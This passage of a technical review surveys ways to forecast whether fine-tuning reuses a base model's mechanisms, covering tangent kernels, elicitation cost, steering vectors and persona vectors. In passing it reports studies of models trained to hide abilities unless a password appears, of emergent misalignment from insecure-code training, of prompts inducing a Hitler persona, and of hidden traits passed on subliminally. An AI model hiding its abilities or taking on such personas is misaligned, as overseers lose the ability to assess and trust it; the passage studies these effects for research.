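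The paper attributes the failures to badly fitting prompts. For instance, the prompt for question types was only a colon, and the prompts for implication put "Maybe" between two sentences where it makes no grammatical sense. This explanation is plausible given how much wording mattered elsewhere, but it was proposed after the results were known.

### A different kernel for Adam

Developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimizer that scales each weight's step by the recent history of its gradients. The kernel above describes plain gradient descent, so Malladi and colleagues derived another one. Early in training, and with a small learning rate, Adam moves every weight by about the same amount, and only the direction depends on the gradient. The kernel then becomes

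K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · sign(∇f(x′; θ₀))

where sign replaces each entry by +1 or −1. This kernel is not symmetric, since swapping x and x′ changes its value, and that makes it harder to fit. On question types with 16 examples per label it scored only 22.7%, compared with 58.1% for a version that takes signs on both sides and 79.6% for fine-tuning. On most other tasks the two versions did about equally well.

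The derivation covers only early training. Malladi and colleagues cite Littwin and Yang's result that, with large batches, no kernel can describe Adam in general, including late in training. A short run on a few dozen examples may never leave the early phase, but a developer's full post-training run could.

The result on news topics also depends on the optimizer's settings. The kernel solved this task, but fine-tuning with Adam did not show kernel behaviour. Malladi and colleagues suggest that a very small learning rate would have been enough for this task. They think the model left the kernel regime because they selected a larger rate when searching for the best accuracy.

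### A test to run before training

All of these checks for kernel behaviour need the finished model. Malladi and colleagues also propose a test that doesn't, and that takes little compute. It is based on whether the task is "natural" for the way the model was pretrained, meaning that the error without fine-tuning would fall to zero as the model became infinitely wide. They prove that, under some technical conditions, fine-tuning with a prompt on such a task shows kernel behaviour in the infinite-width limit. Roughly, this is because a model that can already almost do the task has to change very little.

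Nobody can train an infinitely wide model, so the test compares two models of different widths. It averages χ, the slope of the loss, over the task's examples in each model. The task may be natural if this average is lower in the wider model, and otherwise it fails the test.

They tried this on nine tasks with RoBERTa-base, which is 768 units wide, and RoBERTa-large, which is 1,024 units wide.

| Task | Base | Large |
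|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (MR) | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Sentiment of product reviews | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Whether a phrase is positive | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Whether a sentence is subjective | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Whether a sentence answers a question | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Whether one sentence implies another (RTE) | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Whether two sentences mean the same | 0.56 | 0.52 |
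| Whether two questions mean the same | 0.49 | 0.52 |

Two of the nine tasks, judging phrases and matching sentences to questions, are on the paper's list of tasks that consistently lacked kernel behaviour. If the other seven count as kernel tasks, the test gets six of the nine right, one fewer than always predicting kernel behaviour would. The two exceptions correctly fail the test, but so do three kernel tasks, including SST-2, one of the clearest cases of kernel behaviour.

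This preliminary trial doesn't refute the idea, because RoBERTa-large is deeper as well as wider, and some of the differences are only 0.01. A fair trial would need pairs of models that differ only in width, which are hard to find among public models.

The base model's accuracy on a task before training does not reliably predict whether the kernel will solve it. The kernel solved a task of matching sentences to questions, where RoBERTa started close to chance, but failed on MNLI and SNLI, where RoBERTa started at 48% and 50%, well above the roughly 33% expected from guessing.

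### Forcing the model to stay close

A developer who cannot predict whether training will stay in the kernel regime could try to keep it there. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2025), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, add a penalty to the loss that grows as the weights move away from the base model:

loss + (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖²

They prove that this penalty limits how far the weights can move from their starting values, no matter how long training lasts, and that the limit shrinks as λ grows. They also bound how far the fine-tuned model's outputs can drift from those of the linearized model. The proofs assume a squared loss and plain gradient descent, while the experiments used a different loss and a variant of Adam.

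They tested the penalty with LoRA at rank 8 on RoBERTa-base, using KL divergence to compare the fine-tuned model with its linearized version. KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and is 0 when they are identical. On a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical, a penalty of λ = 10 reduced the divergence from 0.21 to 0.14 and left accuracy at about 80%. A penalty of 50 reduced it to 0.11 but lowered accuracy by 5 points. On film reviews, strong penalties brought the two models closer together, but weak ones left them slightly further apart than no penalty did.

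Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also use the kernel to forecast how well a run will go. They compute K for 32 training examples and take its condition number, the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest, after adding a small constant to both. Eigenvalues measure how strongly the kernel responds to different patterns of labels, so a high ratio means that some patterns are much harder to learn than others. When they trained the same attention weights in three layers on four tasks, a lower condition number went with higher accuracy:

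| Task | Condition number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Grammaticality | 2,320 | 73.3% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 451 | 83.6% |
| Yelp reviews | 39 | 88.2% |
| IMDb reviews | 10 | 89.5% |

Four tasks is a small sample, and the tasks differ in many ways besides their kernels. The forecast is also less useful for choosing how to train on a single task. On the Yelp reviews, the condition number ranged from 39 to 4,167 depending on the choice of layers, while accuracy stayed between 88.20% and 88.24%.

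In any case this is a forecast of performance, not of mechanism.

### Larger models and longer runs

In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) later tested the kernel on reasoning models, which developers often train by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They compared published models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters to first-order approximations around their base models. The KL divergence between each model and its approximation was between 0.04 and 0.125 for four models trained by reinforcement learning, and 12.7 and 17.9 for two trained by supervised fine-tuning.

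They also computed the kernel of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 256 examples, before and after training. Reinforcement learning barely changed it, while supervised fine-tuning changed it much more.

Part of this contrast may come from how much each run changed the model. A first-order approximation is bound to be good when the model has barely changed. In the two-weight model, the approximation misses a slope of 1.1 by only 0.002, but assuming no change misses it by only 0.1. A KL divergence of 0.04 is therefore most informative when compared with the divergence between the fine-tuned model and its base model. The number of changed weights doesn't explain the contrast by itself, because about 70% of the weights in one of the two supervised models were unchanged, which is within the range for the models trained by reinforcement learning.

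The fixed-kernel approximation began to break down when Nguyen and colleagues trained only on hard mathematics problems and extended the run from 512 steps to 2,048. Over the same period, the model learned to solve more of the problems that its base model had never solved, and forgot some of the easy ones. The approximation was therefore least accurate when the model gained the most new ability, which is also when a forecast that fine-tuning will reuse a mechanism would be most likely to fail.

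The learning rate matters too. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) finds that, among fine-tuning runs that reach the same training loss, activations move further from the base model's at high learning rates than at low ones. The features that sparse autoencoders find in Gemma 3 show the same pattern. This fits the letter counters, where low learning rates tended to preserve the old counter. The base model and the data are therefore not enough to predict which regime a run will be in.

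### A good fit does not identify the mechanism

Even if kernel regression correctly predicted every answer of a fine-tuned letter counter, that would be equally consistent with reuse and replacement. Matching only its accuracy is weaker evidence still, because very different methods can have similar error rates. In *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025) found that regression with the tangent kernel had almost the same error as regression with another kernel that ignores training. They also found that adding a layer to a network did not change its error in the way the corresponding kernel predicted.

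Measuring the kernel before and after training is a better test, but even a fixed kernel does not guarantee reuse. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) show why in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, using a network that is essentially many copies of the two-weight model, one for each input feature. Pretraining gives each feature a first-layer weight w. Before fine-tuning, they reset all the output weights to the same size, γ. Each feature's factor in the kernel is then proportional to w² + γ².

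Suppose pretraining used one feature, with w = 2, and ignored another, with w = 0. If γ = 1, the factors are 5 and 1, so fine-tuning learns much faster from the feature that pretraining used. If γ = 10, the factors are 104 and 100, so pretraining hardly matters. Anguita and colleagues show that large values of γ put the network in the lazy regime, so its kernel stays fixed, but the network makes almost no use of what it learned in pretraining.

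At intermediate settings, the network both reuses pretrained features and refines them, which changes the kernel. Image classifiers showed signs of this too. After fine-tuning, their final-layer activations varied along fewer dimensions, and those dimensions were largely shared with the pretrained model.

The case in which the kernel stays fixed but the model doesn't reuse its features depends on resetting the output weights. Fine-tuning a chat model normally keeps those weights, so this failure seems more likely when someone adds a new output layer for classification. The opposite failure, in which the kernel changes although the model reuses its features, doesn't require a reset and occurs even in the two-weight model.

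The claim that the kernel regime builds no new features also depends on what counts as a feature. In a very wide network, each activation may change negligibly while thousands of these changes together change the output. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) argues that one can define features that evolve during lazy training. A circuit made of many such small changes could be new in the sense that matters for reuse, even if every gradient looked the same as before.

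A kernel also combines the effects of all the trained weights into one number for each pair of inputs. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues split it into a sum with one term per layer, which shows how much each layer's weights would contribute to a change in the output. But the weights that change can be outside the components that do most of the computation, as when the letter counter changes only its marking step. A later section covers a different method, which extrapolates the circuit itself from gradients.

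### What can be computed beforehand, and at what cost

The base model and the training data are enough to compute the kernel, its condition number and kernel regression's predictions. *Helpful or Harmful Data* (2024) uses such predictions instead of repeated fine-tuning to estimate how much each training example helps or harms a prediction.

 Nguyen and colleagues use a measure of how well the kernel suits a set of labels y:

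alignment = yᵀKy / (‖K‖ ‖y‖²)

The kernel's alignment with the labels is high when examples with the same label have similar gradients. In small image classifiers pretrained on few examples of some digits, alignment was lower for those digits, and the models took longer to learn them. Low alignment could therefore indicate that the existing features are a poor match for the task. Whether and how fine-tuning changes those features still depends on the length of the run and the learning rate.

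None of these calculations shows whether the kernel will stay fixed. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that it does for sufficiently wide pretrained transformers, but the proof doesn't establish whether a particular model is wide enough. A developer needs the fine-tuned weights to check, and by then can measure the mechanism directly.

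Computing the kernel is fairly quick for small models. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues needed between 33 and 245 seconds to compute one on 32 examples, while fine-tuning took between 187 and 46,096 seconds. They reduced the computation by using only the about 36,800 weights that LoRA was training in the chosen layers.

When every weight is included, a gradient has one entry per weight. At two bytes per entry, one gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 gigabytes, and 256 take about 4 terabytes. Each output also needs its own gradient, so a task with six labels needs six per example, and a model that writes text has a separate output for every vocabulary token at every position. Researchers therefore have to choose a few outputs, a few layers or a small sample. They can also use random projections, which compress the gradients while roughly preserving their inner products. Malladi and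 colleagues use the same mathematics to show that LoRA with a high enough rank has nearly the same kernel as full fine-tuning, at least for plain gradient descent.

No published study appears to have compared the fit of a kernel with a measured change in a circuit. Nguyen and colleagues come closest by reporting changes in both the kernel and the activations, but neither measurement shows which components produce the behaviour.

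A first comparison could use existing models. Du and colleagues found that one kind of post-training preserved the direction for truthfulness but largely replaced the one for refusal. A researcher could compute the kernel before and after that training, separately for true and false statements and for harmful requests. If the kernel changed much more on the harmful requests, kernel change would at least track the difference in mechanism. If it changed equally on both, there would be little reason to expect a forecast of the kernel to help predict reuse.

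## Elicitation cost: how little it takes to bring out a behaviour

A behaviour's elicitation cost is the smallest amount of data, compute or trained parameters needed to bring it out. A forecaster can try to measure this instead of calculating how training would change the model. If a prompt, a few examples or a handful of trained parameters are enough, they can hardly have supplied the whole mechanism, so the base model probably had most of it already, and full fine-tuning would probably reuse it.

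Several groups have measured how much intervention it takes to bring out a behaviour. Their results mostly support the claim that an ability comes from the base model if a small intervention can elicit it. Few researchers have checked whether full fine-tuning then uses the same mechanism as the small intervention.

### Three costs and a common scale

A forecaster can count examples in the prompt, training examples or trained parameters. These counts can rank the same two tasks differently, as in this invented case:

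| Task | Examples in the prompt | Training examples | Trained parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing out the working before answering a maths problem | 4 | 5,000 | 20 |
| Using 100 made-up code words | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |

Getting a model to write out its working takes fewer prompt examples and parameters than teaching it the code words, but more training examples. Training a few parameters may be enough to make a model write longer answers, but it may take thousands of problems if the only feedback is whether each final answer was right. A hundred examples can list all the code words, but the model cannot infer any of them without being shown it, and it needs enough parameters to store them.

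Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, put all three costs on one scale. They ask how long a computer program must be to reach a given score on a task if it can use the model's weights for free:

C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given weights θ

The program contains a prompt, some training data or a set of trained parameters. Prompts and data are compressed using the model itself, so text to which the model assigns high probability adds little to the program's length.

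On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the pretrained models scored between 3% and 30% without help. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo3 to 72%. With the same methods, a 7-billion-parameter Olmo3 scored at most 67.6% after pretraining and 1.1% with random weights, which is strong evidence that the ability came from pretraining and not from the programs.

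The program length needed depends heavily on the target score, though. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, reached its best GSM8K score only with a program of about 6 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model's own weights. After the developers' post-training, lengthening the program beyond 10,000 bits made little difference. That post-training included the GSM8K training data, so when fine-tuning starts from a finished chat model, a short program may be enough partly because the model was already trained on the task.

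### How few parameters are enough

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) shrink LoRA until it trains only a few numbers. Each weight matrix W becomes

W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vₖPₖ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V describe the strongest directions in W itself (two of them in the main experiments). The P matrices are random and fixed. Training sets only the numbers v, which many weight matrices can share. Thirteen such numbers, at 16 bits each, take up as much space as 26 letters of plain text. They can adjust what the model already computes, but they hold too little information to encode much of a new way of doing mathematics.

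The table gives average scores on six maths benchmarks for Qwen2.5 models trained by reinforcement learning on hard maths problems. It also gives the share of full fine-tuning's gain that each smaller update recovered.

| Model | Trained parameters | Score | Share of full gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | None | 32.7 | 0% |
| | 16 | 37.1 | 29% |
| | 252 | 45.0 | 80% |
| | All | 48.0 | 100% |
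| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 40.3 | 0% |
| | 13 | 50.1 | 66% |
| | 196 | 53.2 | 87% |
| | All | 55.2 | 100% |

The scores for no training and full training come from another group's experiments, so differences in testing could affect the shares. The size of the gain on GSM8K is also unclear, because Morris and colleagues report that training 13 parameters raised the 7-billion-parameter model from 76% to 91%, but elsewhere they give its starting score as 88%.

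The training method matters as well. With supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, 13 parameters brought the same model to only 83% on GSM8K, and 120 parameters to 84%, compared with 95% for reinforcement learning. The proposed explanation is that supervised training makes the model store irrelevant details of the solutions, while a reward indicates only what led to a right answer. The number of parameters needed with one method is therefore a poor guide to the number needed with the other. Reinforcement learning needed few parameters, but it used all 7,500 training problems.

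*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports a similar pattern across several model families and kinds of task. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gain from full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. An S-shaped (logistic) curve fits the relationship between the number of parameters trained and the gain recovered.

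How easy a behaviour seems to bring out can depend on whether we count training examples or trained parameters. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* describes fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Instruct models on as few as 29 reasoning traces from DeepSeek R1. Reasoning improved substantially at 32 billion parameters, but the gains were small or negative at 7 billion. Yet training only 13 parameters gave a model of that smaller size two thirds of the full gain from reinforcement learning. Someone who tried only the 29 traces could have concluded that the smaller model lacked the ability.

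Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already in the model and that training mainly changed its style, for instance by making its answers longer. They also found that Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to perform equally well, perhaps because Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining.

### Rare abilities and missing ones

A base model may have an ability but show it so rarely that a normal test misses it. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, explain how reinforcement learning can then seem to create the ability. Such training often includes a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the base model. If p₀ is the base model's probability for an answer, q is the fine-tuned model's and R is the reward, the ideal result of training satisfies

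log[q(a)/q(b)] = log[p₀(a)/p₀(b)] + [R(a) − R(b)]/β

Suppose the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and a right answer earns one point more than a wrong one. The fine-tuned model would be right 13% of the time with β = 0.2 and 96% of the time with β = 0.1. A sample of 1,000 answers from the base model would have had a 63% chance of including at least one right answer, even though the fine-tuned model seems to have a new ability.

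Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, tested whether such sampling predicts how fast a model learns. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 800 medical terms and their database codes, such as "ataxia" and HP:0001251. Before training, they asked the model for each code 50 times. It later learned the codes it had got right at least once in an average of 2.9 passes through the data, compared with 11.4 for the others. The difference remained after they accounted for how often the terms and codes appear in the medical literature.

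But the model also learned 70% of the codes it had never produced, compared with 98% of those it had. So although sampling predicted the speed of learning well, a forecast that the model would fail to learn a code it had never produced would usually have been wrong.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure the amount learned in bits, much as Voita and Titov did for probes. They add up the model's loss on each training example just before it trains on that example, then subtract what the finished model would need for the same number of new examples:

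EDL = Σᵢ (loss on example i before training on it) − n × (final test loss)

Suppose two runs of 100 examples both end with a test loss of 0.1 bits. In the first, the loss is 5 bits on each of the first two examples and 0.1 on each of the rest, so the excess description length (EDL) is 9.8 bits. In the second, the loss falls steadily from 5 bits to 0.1 over the whole run, so the EDL is 245 bits. The finished models have the same test loss, but the second learned 25 times as much from its data.

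A single example can be enough when it only has to indicate which of the model's abilities to use. For instance, the right reply to "What is 2 + 2?" could be "4" or "a simple addition problem", and one example shows which the user wants.

Donoway and colleagues provide the best evidence that a low elicitation cost indicates prior knowledge. They report that teaching a model a skill beforehand, such as multiplication in one notation, reduced the information it needed for the target task by a factor of 10 to 100. *Bits That Count* also links low EDL to prior knowledge in controlled experiments, and finds the difference between elicitation and teaching across several model families.

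EDL is not itself a forecast, because computing it requires the finished model's test loss. Donoway and colleagues also warn that it measures how much the model's predictions improve but does not show how the model makes them.

### Previewing a run in the prompt

In a forum post, a group of researchers argue that putting some of the training data in a prompt is usually a poor way to preview a fine-tuning run when the test questions differ from that data. For instance, a model fine-tuned on code with security flaws may start giving harmful answers on other subjects, but they say that putting such examples in the prompt does not have this effect.

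They therefore trained models to make the prediction. They fine-tuned a separate copy of a model on bad advice about each subject, such as careers or finance, and recorded how each copy answered questions on other subjects. Then they showed the original model some of a copy's training examples and a question on another subject, and trained it to answer as that copy had. They used 50 subjects for this training and kept 50 for testing.

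With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, this method predicted the harmfulness of the copies' answers better than ordinary prompting did, and better than baselines that shuffled the true results between subjects. It failed with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, but one of the shuffled baselines was almost perfect for that model, so the choice of training data had made hardly any difference. The method also predicted everyday preferences well, such as how people with a certain dream job handle stress.

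The researchers say they have not tested it on generalization that is truly hard to predict. They tried to reproduce such cases in models of up to 14 billion parameters and could not.

Prompting alone can sometimes produce surprising generalization too. *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* reports that a model's alignment fell substantially when its prompt contained harmless biographical details that fit Adolf Hitler, such as his favourite music. When the prompt mixed tagged details of this kind with untagged facts about being an AI, the model took on Hitler's persona if the question was tagged.

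All these predictions concern what the model will write. A later section covers a method that uses examples in the prompt to predict which internal features fine-tuning will shift.

### Where the inference can fail

A model that needs few examples to show a behaviour may be learning it quickly rather than using a specific mechanism it already has. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, gave 18 models up to 1,024 strings, either in the prompt or as training data, from artificial languages the models could not have learned in pretraining. The models had to give correct strings a higher probability than slightly altered ones, and some did nearly as well from the prompt as after fine-tuning. Those models already had a general ability to pick up patterns, but not the grammar itself.

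Ghosh and colleagues also found that the prompted and fine-tuned versions of a model assigned similar probabilities to the same strings when they had learned only part of a language. The probabilities diverged as the number of examples grew. A prompt may therefore preview a short training run better than a long one.

Different outputs do not prove that the mechanisms differ, but there are other reasons to expect that they do. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) cites research suggesting that learning from a prompt and learning through weight changes may rely on different circuits, which compete during training. *The Geometry of Prompting* (2025) reports that even prompts that work about equally well can have different effects inside the model. In the code-word task, a prompted model can look up each word in the list, while a fine-tuned model has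 to recall it from its weights.

A high elicitation cost does not prove that the mechanism is missing. Vergara-Browne and colleagues can only give upper limits on program length, because nobody can rule out a shorter program. A model may also have an ability that earlier training suppressed. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password. Without the password, fine-tuning brought out the hidden abilities best, while prompts with a few examples worked only fairly well. Someone who relied on prompts would have overestimated how much these models still had to learn.

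Counting trained parameters avoids some of these problems, because 13 parameters are too few to store a new grammar or a hundred code words. But 13 parameters could still form a wrapper, like the one that adds 1 to the old letter count, even when full training on more varied data would have changed the counter itself or built a new one. Trained steering vectors have the same limitation.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin's study of biased answers comes closest to testing whether light and extensive training lead to the same mechanism. The same few heads mattered in two fine-tuned versions, one trained on only about 200 examples, but the study covers one behaviour in one model family. A broader test would elicit many behaviours with methods that need little data or compute, identify the components involved, and then disable those components in fully fine-tuned models. It would need to include tasks that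 no such method can bring out, where replacement seems most likely.

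## Activation steering as a baseline for forecasting reuse

A steering vector is the same for every input. If adding one makes the base model match the performance of a fine-tuned model, the base model's own weights must be producing everything that differs between answers. It is then natural to predict that fine-tuning will reuse existing mechanisms and change only how strongly the model relies on them.

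Steering is itself a restricted kind of fine-tuning. *Why Steering Works* (2026) points out that adding a vector v with strength m after a layer is the same as changing that layer's bias, the constant it adds to its output:

Wh + b + mv = Wh + (b + mv)

A forecaster cannot apply the rule as stated before training, because "matches fine-tuning" compares the steered model with one that has already been fine-tuned. They would have to set a target score in advance, such as the score a similar model reached after fine-tuning.

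### Three kinds of steering vector

Researchers use the name "steering vector" for three things that require different information.

| Vector | How to make it | What it requires | What it offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-derived | Average the base model's activations where a behaviour or concept is present, and subtract the average where it is absent | The base model and contrasting texts | A true forecast |
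| Trained | Freeze the weights and train only the vector on the task | The base model and the training data | A very small fine-tuning run |
| Extracted | Average the difference between the fine-tuned and base models' activations on the same prompts | The finished model | Hindsight |

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), for example, uses an extracted vector. At each layer it is

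v = (1/N) Σᵢ [h_fine-tuned(xᵢ) − h_base(xᵢ)]

A trained vector can support a forecast because it uses nothing from the full fine-tuning run, unlike an extracted vector, which can only describe what that run did. But the trained vector still comes from gradient descent on the same task, so its success is the same kind of evidence as the success of the 13 parameters that Morris and colleagues trained.

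### Fine-tuning that acts like one vector

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) made all three kinds. They studied cases where a model draws a conclusion that no single training example states. In one task, Gemma 3 12B learned the distance and direction of "City 12345" from other cities, then had to identify the city. In another, it learned to choose risky options, then had to describe its own attitude to risk.

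They trained rank-64 LoRAs on the model's MLPs, in some runs at a single layer. To see what a single-layer LoRA had learned, they recorded the vector it added at 40 token positions, 20 in a training example and 20 in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. They compared these vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. The absolute value of the similarity was almost always close to 1, so the LoRA pushed along nearly the same line in both texts.

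Trained vectors matched or outperformed LoRA on every task except one with a hidden trigger, where both failed the main test. Extracted vectors matched LoRA in the early layers on a task about unnamed functions, but their results varied more and they generalized less well.

For the city task, subtracting the activation for "City 12345" from the average activation for "London" also gives a base-derived vector. This vector worked well in early layers too, but it was very different from the trained vector. Vectors trained from different random starting points also differed considerably. Someone forecasting from the base-derived vector would therefore have predicted the behaviour correctly but would have been wrong about the direction of the internal change.

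*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to models that can describe a habit they have learned, such as writing insecure code. The paper also used a game in which the model tries to make someone say a target word. The table gives the share of answers in which the model described its habit correctly.

| | Risky choices | Insecure code | Game, "ring" | Game, "spring" |
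|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 32, all layers | 100% | 82% | 72% | 68% |
| LoRA, rank 1, one layer | 100% | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| Extracted vector | 100% | 76% | 64% | 53% |
| Trained vector | 100% | 87% | 66% | 61% |

The vectors nearly match the one-layer LoRA they were meant to reproduce, but on the game they fall 6 to 15 points short of the larger LoRA. Vectors from different tasks also have little in common. In one Qwen model, the cosine similarities between vectors for risky choices and for insecure code ranged from −0.27 to 0.19. Vectors from one task produced the right self-description on the other in only 10% to 22% of answers. There was no general "self-awareness" direction that a forecaster could have found on one task and used on the other.

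The largest test covers 18 models and 26 benchmarks. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, split what LoRA adds at each weight matrix into a part that every input shares and a part that varies:

ΔW z(x) = ΔW μ + ΔW (z(x) − μ)

Here z(x) is the activation entering the matrix and μ is its average over many inputs. On 17 tasks with labelled answers, keeping only the shared part preserved 85% of LoRA's gain, but removing the shared part still preserved 61%, and two other ways of removing it preserved 75% and 84%. Either part could produce most of the gain, so the success of a constant vector does not mean that the fine-tuned model depends on one.

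Gröger and colleagues then trained one vector per layer from scratch. Average accuracy was 74.6% with these vectors, 74.5% with LoRA, 71.8% with full fine-tuning and 62.0% for the base models.

LoRA moved each input's activations in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to the shared direction, but in their control experiment a LoRA with random weights scored 0.84. The activations for different inputs have a lot in common, so almost any fixed matrix will push them roughly the same way, which may explain part of what Wang and colleagues saw. The trained vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.64 with LoRA's shared part, compared with 0.06 for a random LoRA, which is better evidence that vectors and LoRA learn something similar.

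### Reasoning trained through vectors alone

Reinforcement learning on mathematics is a harder case because the model has to write a long solution. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) froze four models and trained only one vector per layer. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K after training on that dataset.

| Model | Base | Vectors | LoRA, rank 4 | Full fine-tuning |
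|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6 | 73.8 | 76.5 | 78.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3 | 79.9 | 85.4 | 86.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 | 70.4 | 74.2 | 76.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0 | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.2 |

In the first three models, the vectors fell 5 to 7 points short of full fine-tuning. LoRA closed 52% to 84% of this gap in these runs, although the paper describes it as closing the gap. Since LoRA can add a different vector for each input, some of the missing accuracy probably depends on changes that vary with the problem. The vectors did better in some other comparisons. On a harder set of problems, for example, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 51.4% with the vectors and 44.5% after full fine-tuning.

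The large gains over the base models are misleading because an answer counted only if the model put it in a special box. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) used different prompts and grading, and measured 51.9% for the same Qwen2.5-1.5B and 45.6% for the same Llama-3.1-8B. So the vectors probably produced much of the gain in these two models by teaching them how to present an answer.

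In a follow-up study, *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) examined how such vectors work. Their vectors again came close to full fine-tuning, averaging 42.9% against 43.8% on six benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They also trained a vector at one layer at a time. The last-layer vector closed about half of the gap between the base model and full fine-tuning, mainly by making the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt gave the base model about three quarters of that vector's gain.

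Vectors at many other layers reached similar accuracy to one another, but the study found signs that they worked in different ways. As the effect of an early vector passed through the model, it became nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained at later layers. If several interventions reach the same score through different mechanisms, a forecaster cannot tell from the score which mechanism full training will use.

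Venhoff and colleagues used steering vectors to study what kind of training leads to reuse. They sorted sentences from models that already reason at length into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result. For each category, they trained a vector that pushed the base model towards the reasoning model's next token. The base model then wrote the solutions, and wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to add.

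The steered base models recovered about 76% of the accuracy gap for four models trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11% for four trained on another model's written reasoning. In two of the reinforcement learning pairs, replacing the vectors with random ones of the same size made the base model worse than no steering. The difference between the two training methods agrees with Nguyen and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning changed the kernel much less than supervised fine-tuning did. It is the clearest sign that steering could distinguish reuse from replacement.

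None of this was available before training, though, because the method uses the finished model throughout. Low recovery could also mean the researchers failed to find good vectors. For models trained on written reasoning, recovery rose from roughly zero in the two smallest to about 20% at 32 billion parameters, which may mean larger base models already have more of the mechanisms.

### Projecting training data onto a trait

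Work on traits comes closest to actually forecasting. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) looked for directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as evil or sycophancy (agreeing with users whether or not they are right). *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers prompt the model to show the trait or to suppress it, and a second model discards answers that do neither or make no sense. The persona vector is the average activation over the answers that show the trait, minus the average over those that suppress it.

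Projecting an activation h onto this vector gives one number, which measures how far the activation lies along the trait:

projection = h · v / ‖v‖

Before fine-tuning, a forecaster can run the planned training examples through the model and compute their projections onto the "evil" persona vector. If the projections are unusually high, the forecaster predicts that training on those examples will make the model more evil. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), persona vectors predicted the personality shifts that followed narrow fine-tuning, and adding or subtracting the vectors controlled those shifts. This is still mainly a forecast of behaviour, though it becomes partly a forecast of mechanism if the fine-tuned model turns out to use the same direction.

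Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning moves a model along directions known in advance. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher's data that seems unrelated to the trait, such as lists of numbers. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that the change in the student's activations increasingly aligned with the teacher's steering vector over the first 1,000 training steps. Alignment stayed at about 0.1 when the teacher had no trait to pass on. *A balloon effect* (2026) uses the base model to predict where a hidden preference for an animal will appear. Among 29 contexts outside the training data, those more similar to the training context in the base model tended to show a larger shift after fine-tuning.

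Other results suggest caution. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) measured how activations shifted in 24 copies of a Qwen model, each fine-tuned to have a different trait. About half the length of each shift lay along a direction common to all of them, so a projection could rise just because the model had been fine-tuned. Traits with opposite effects on behaviour also did not have opposite directions, so a forecaster could not assume, for example, that training on dishonest answers would reverse the change caused by training on honest ones.

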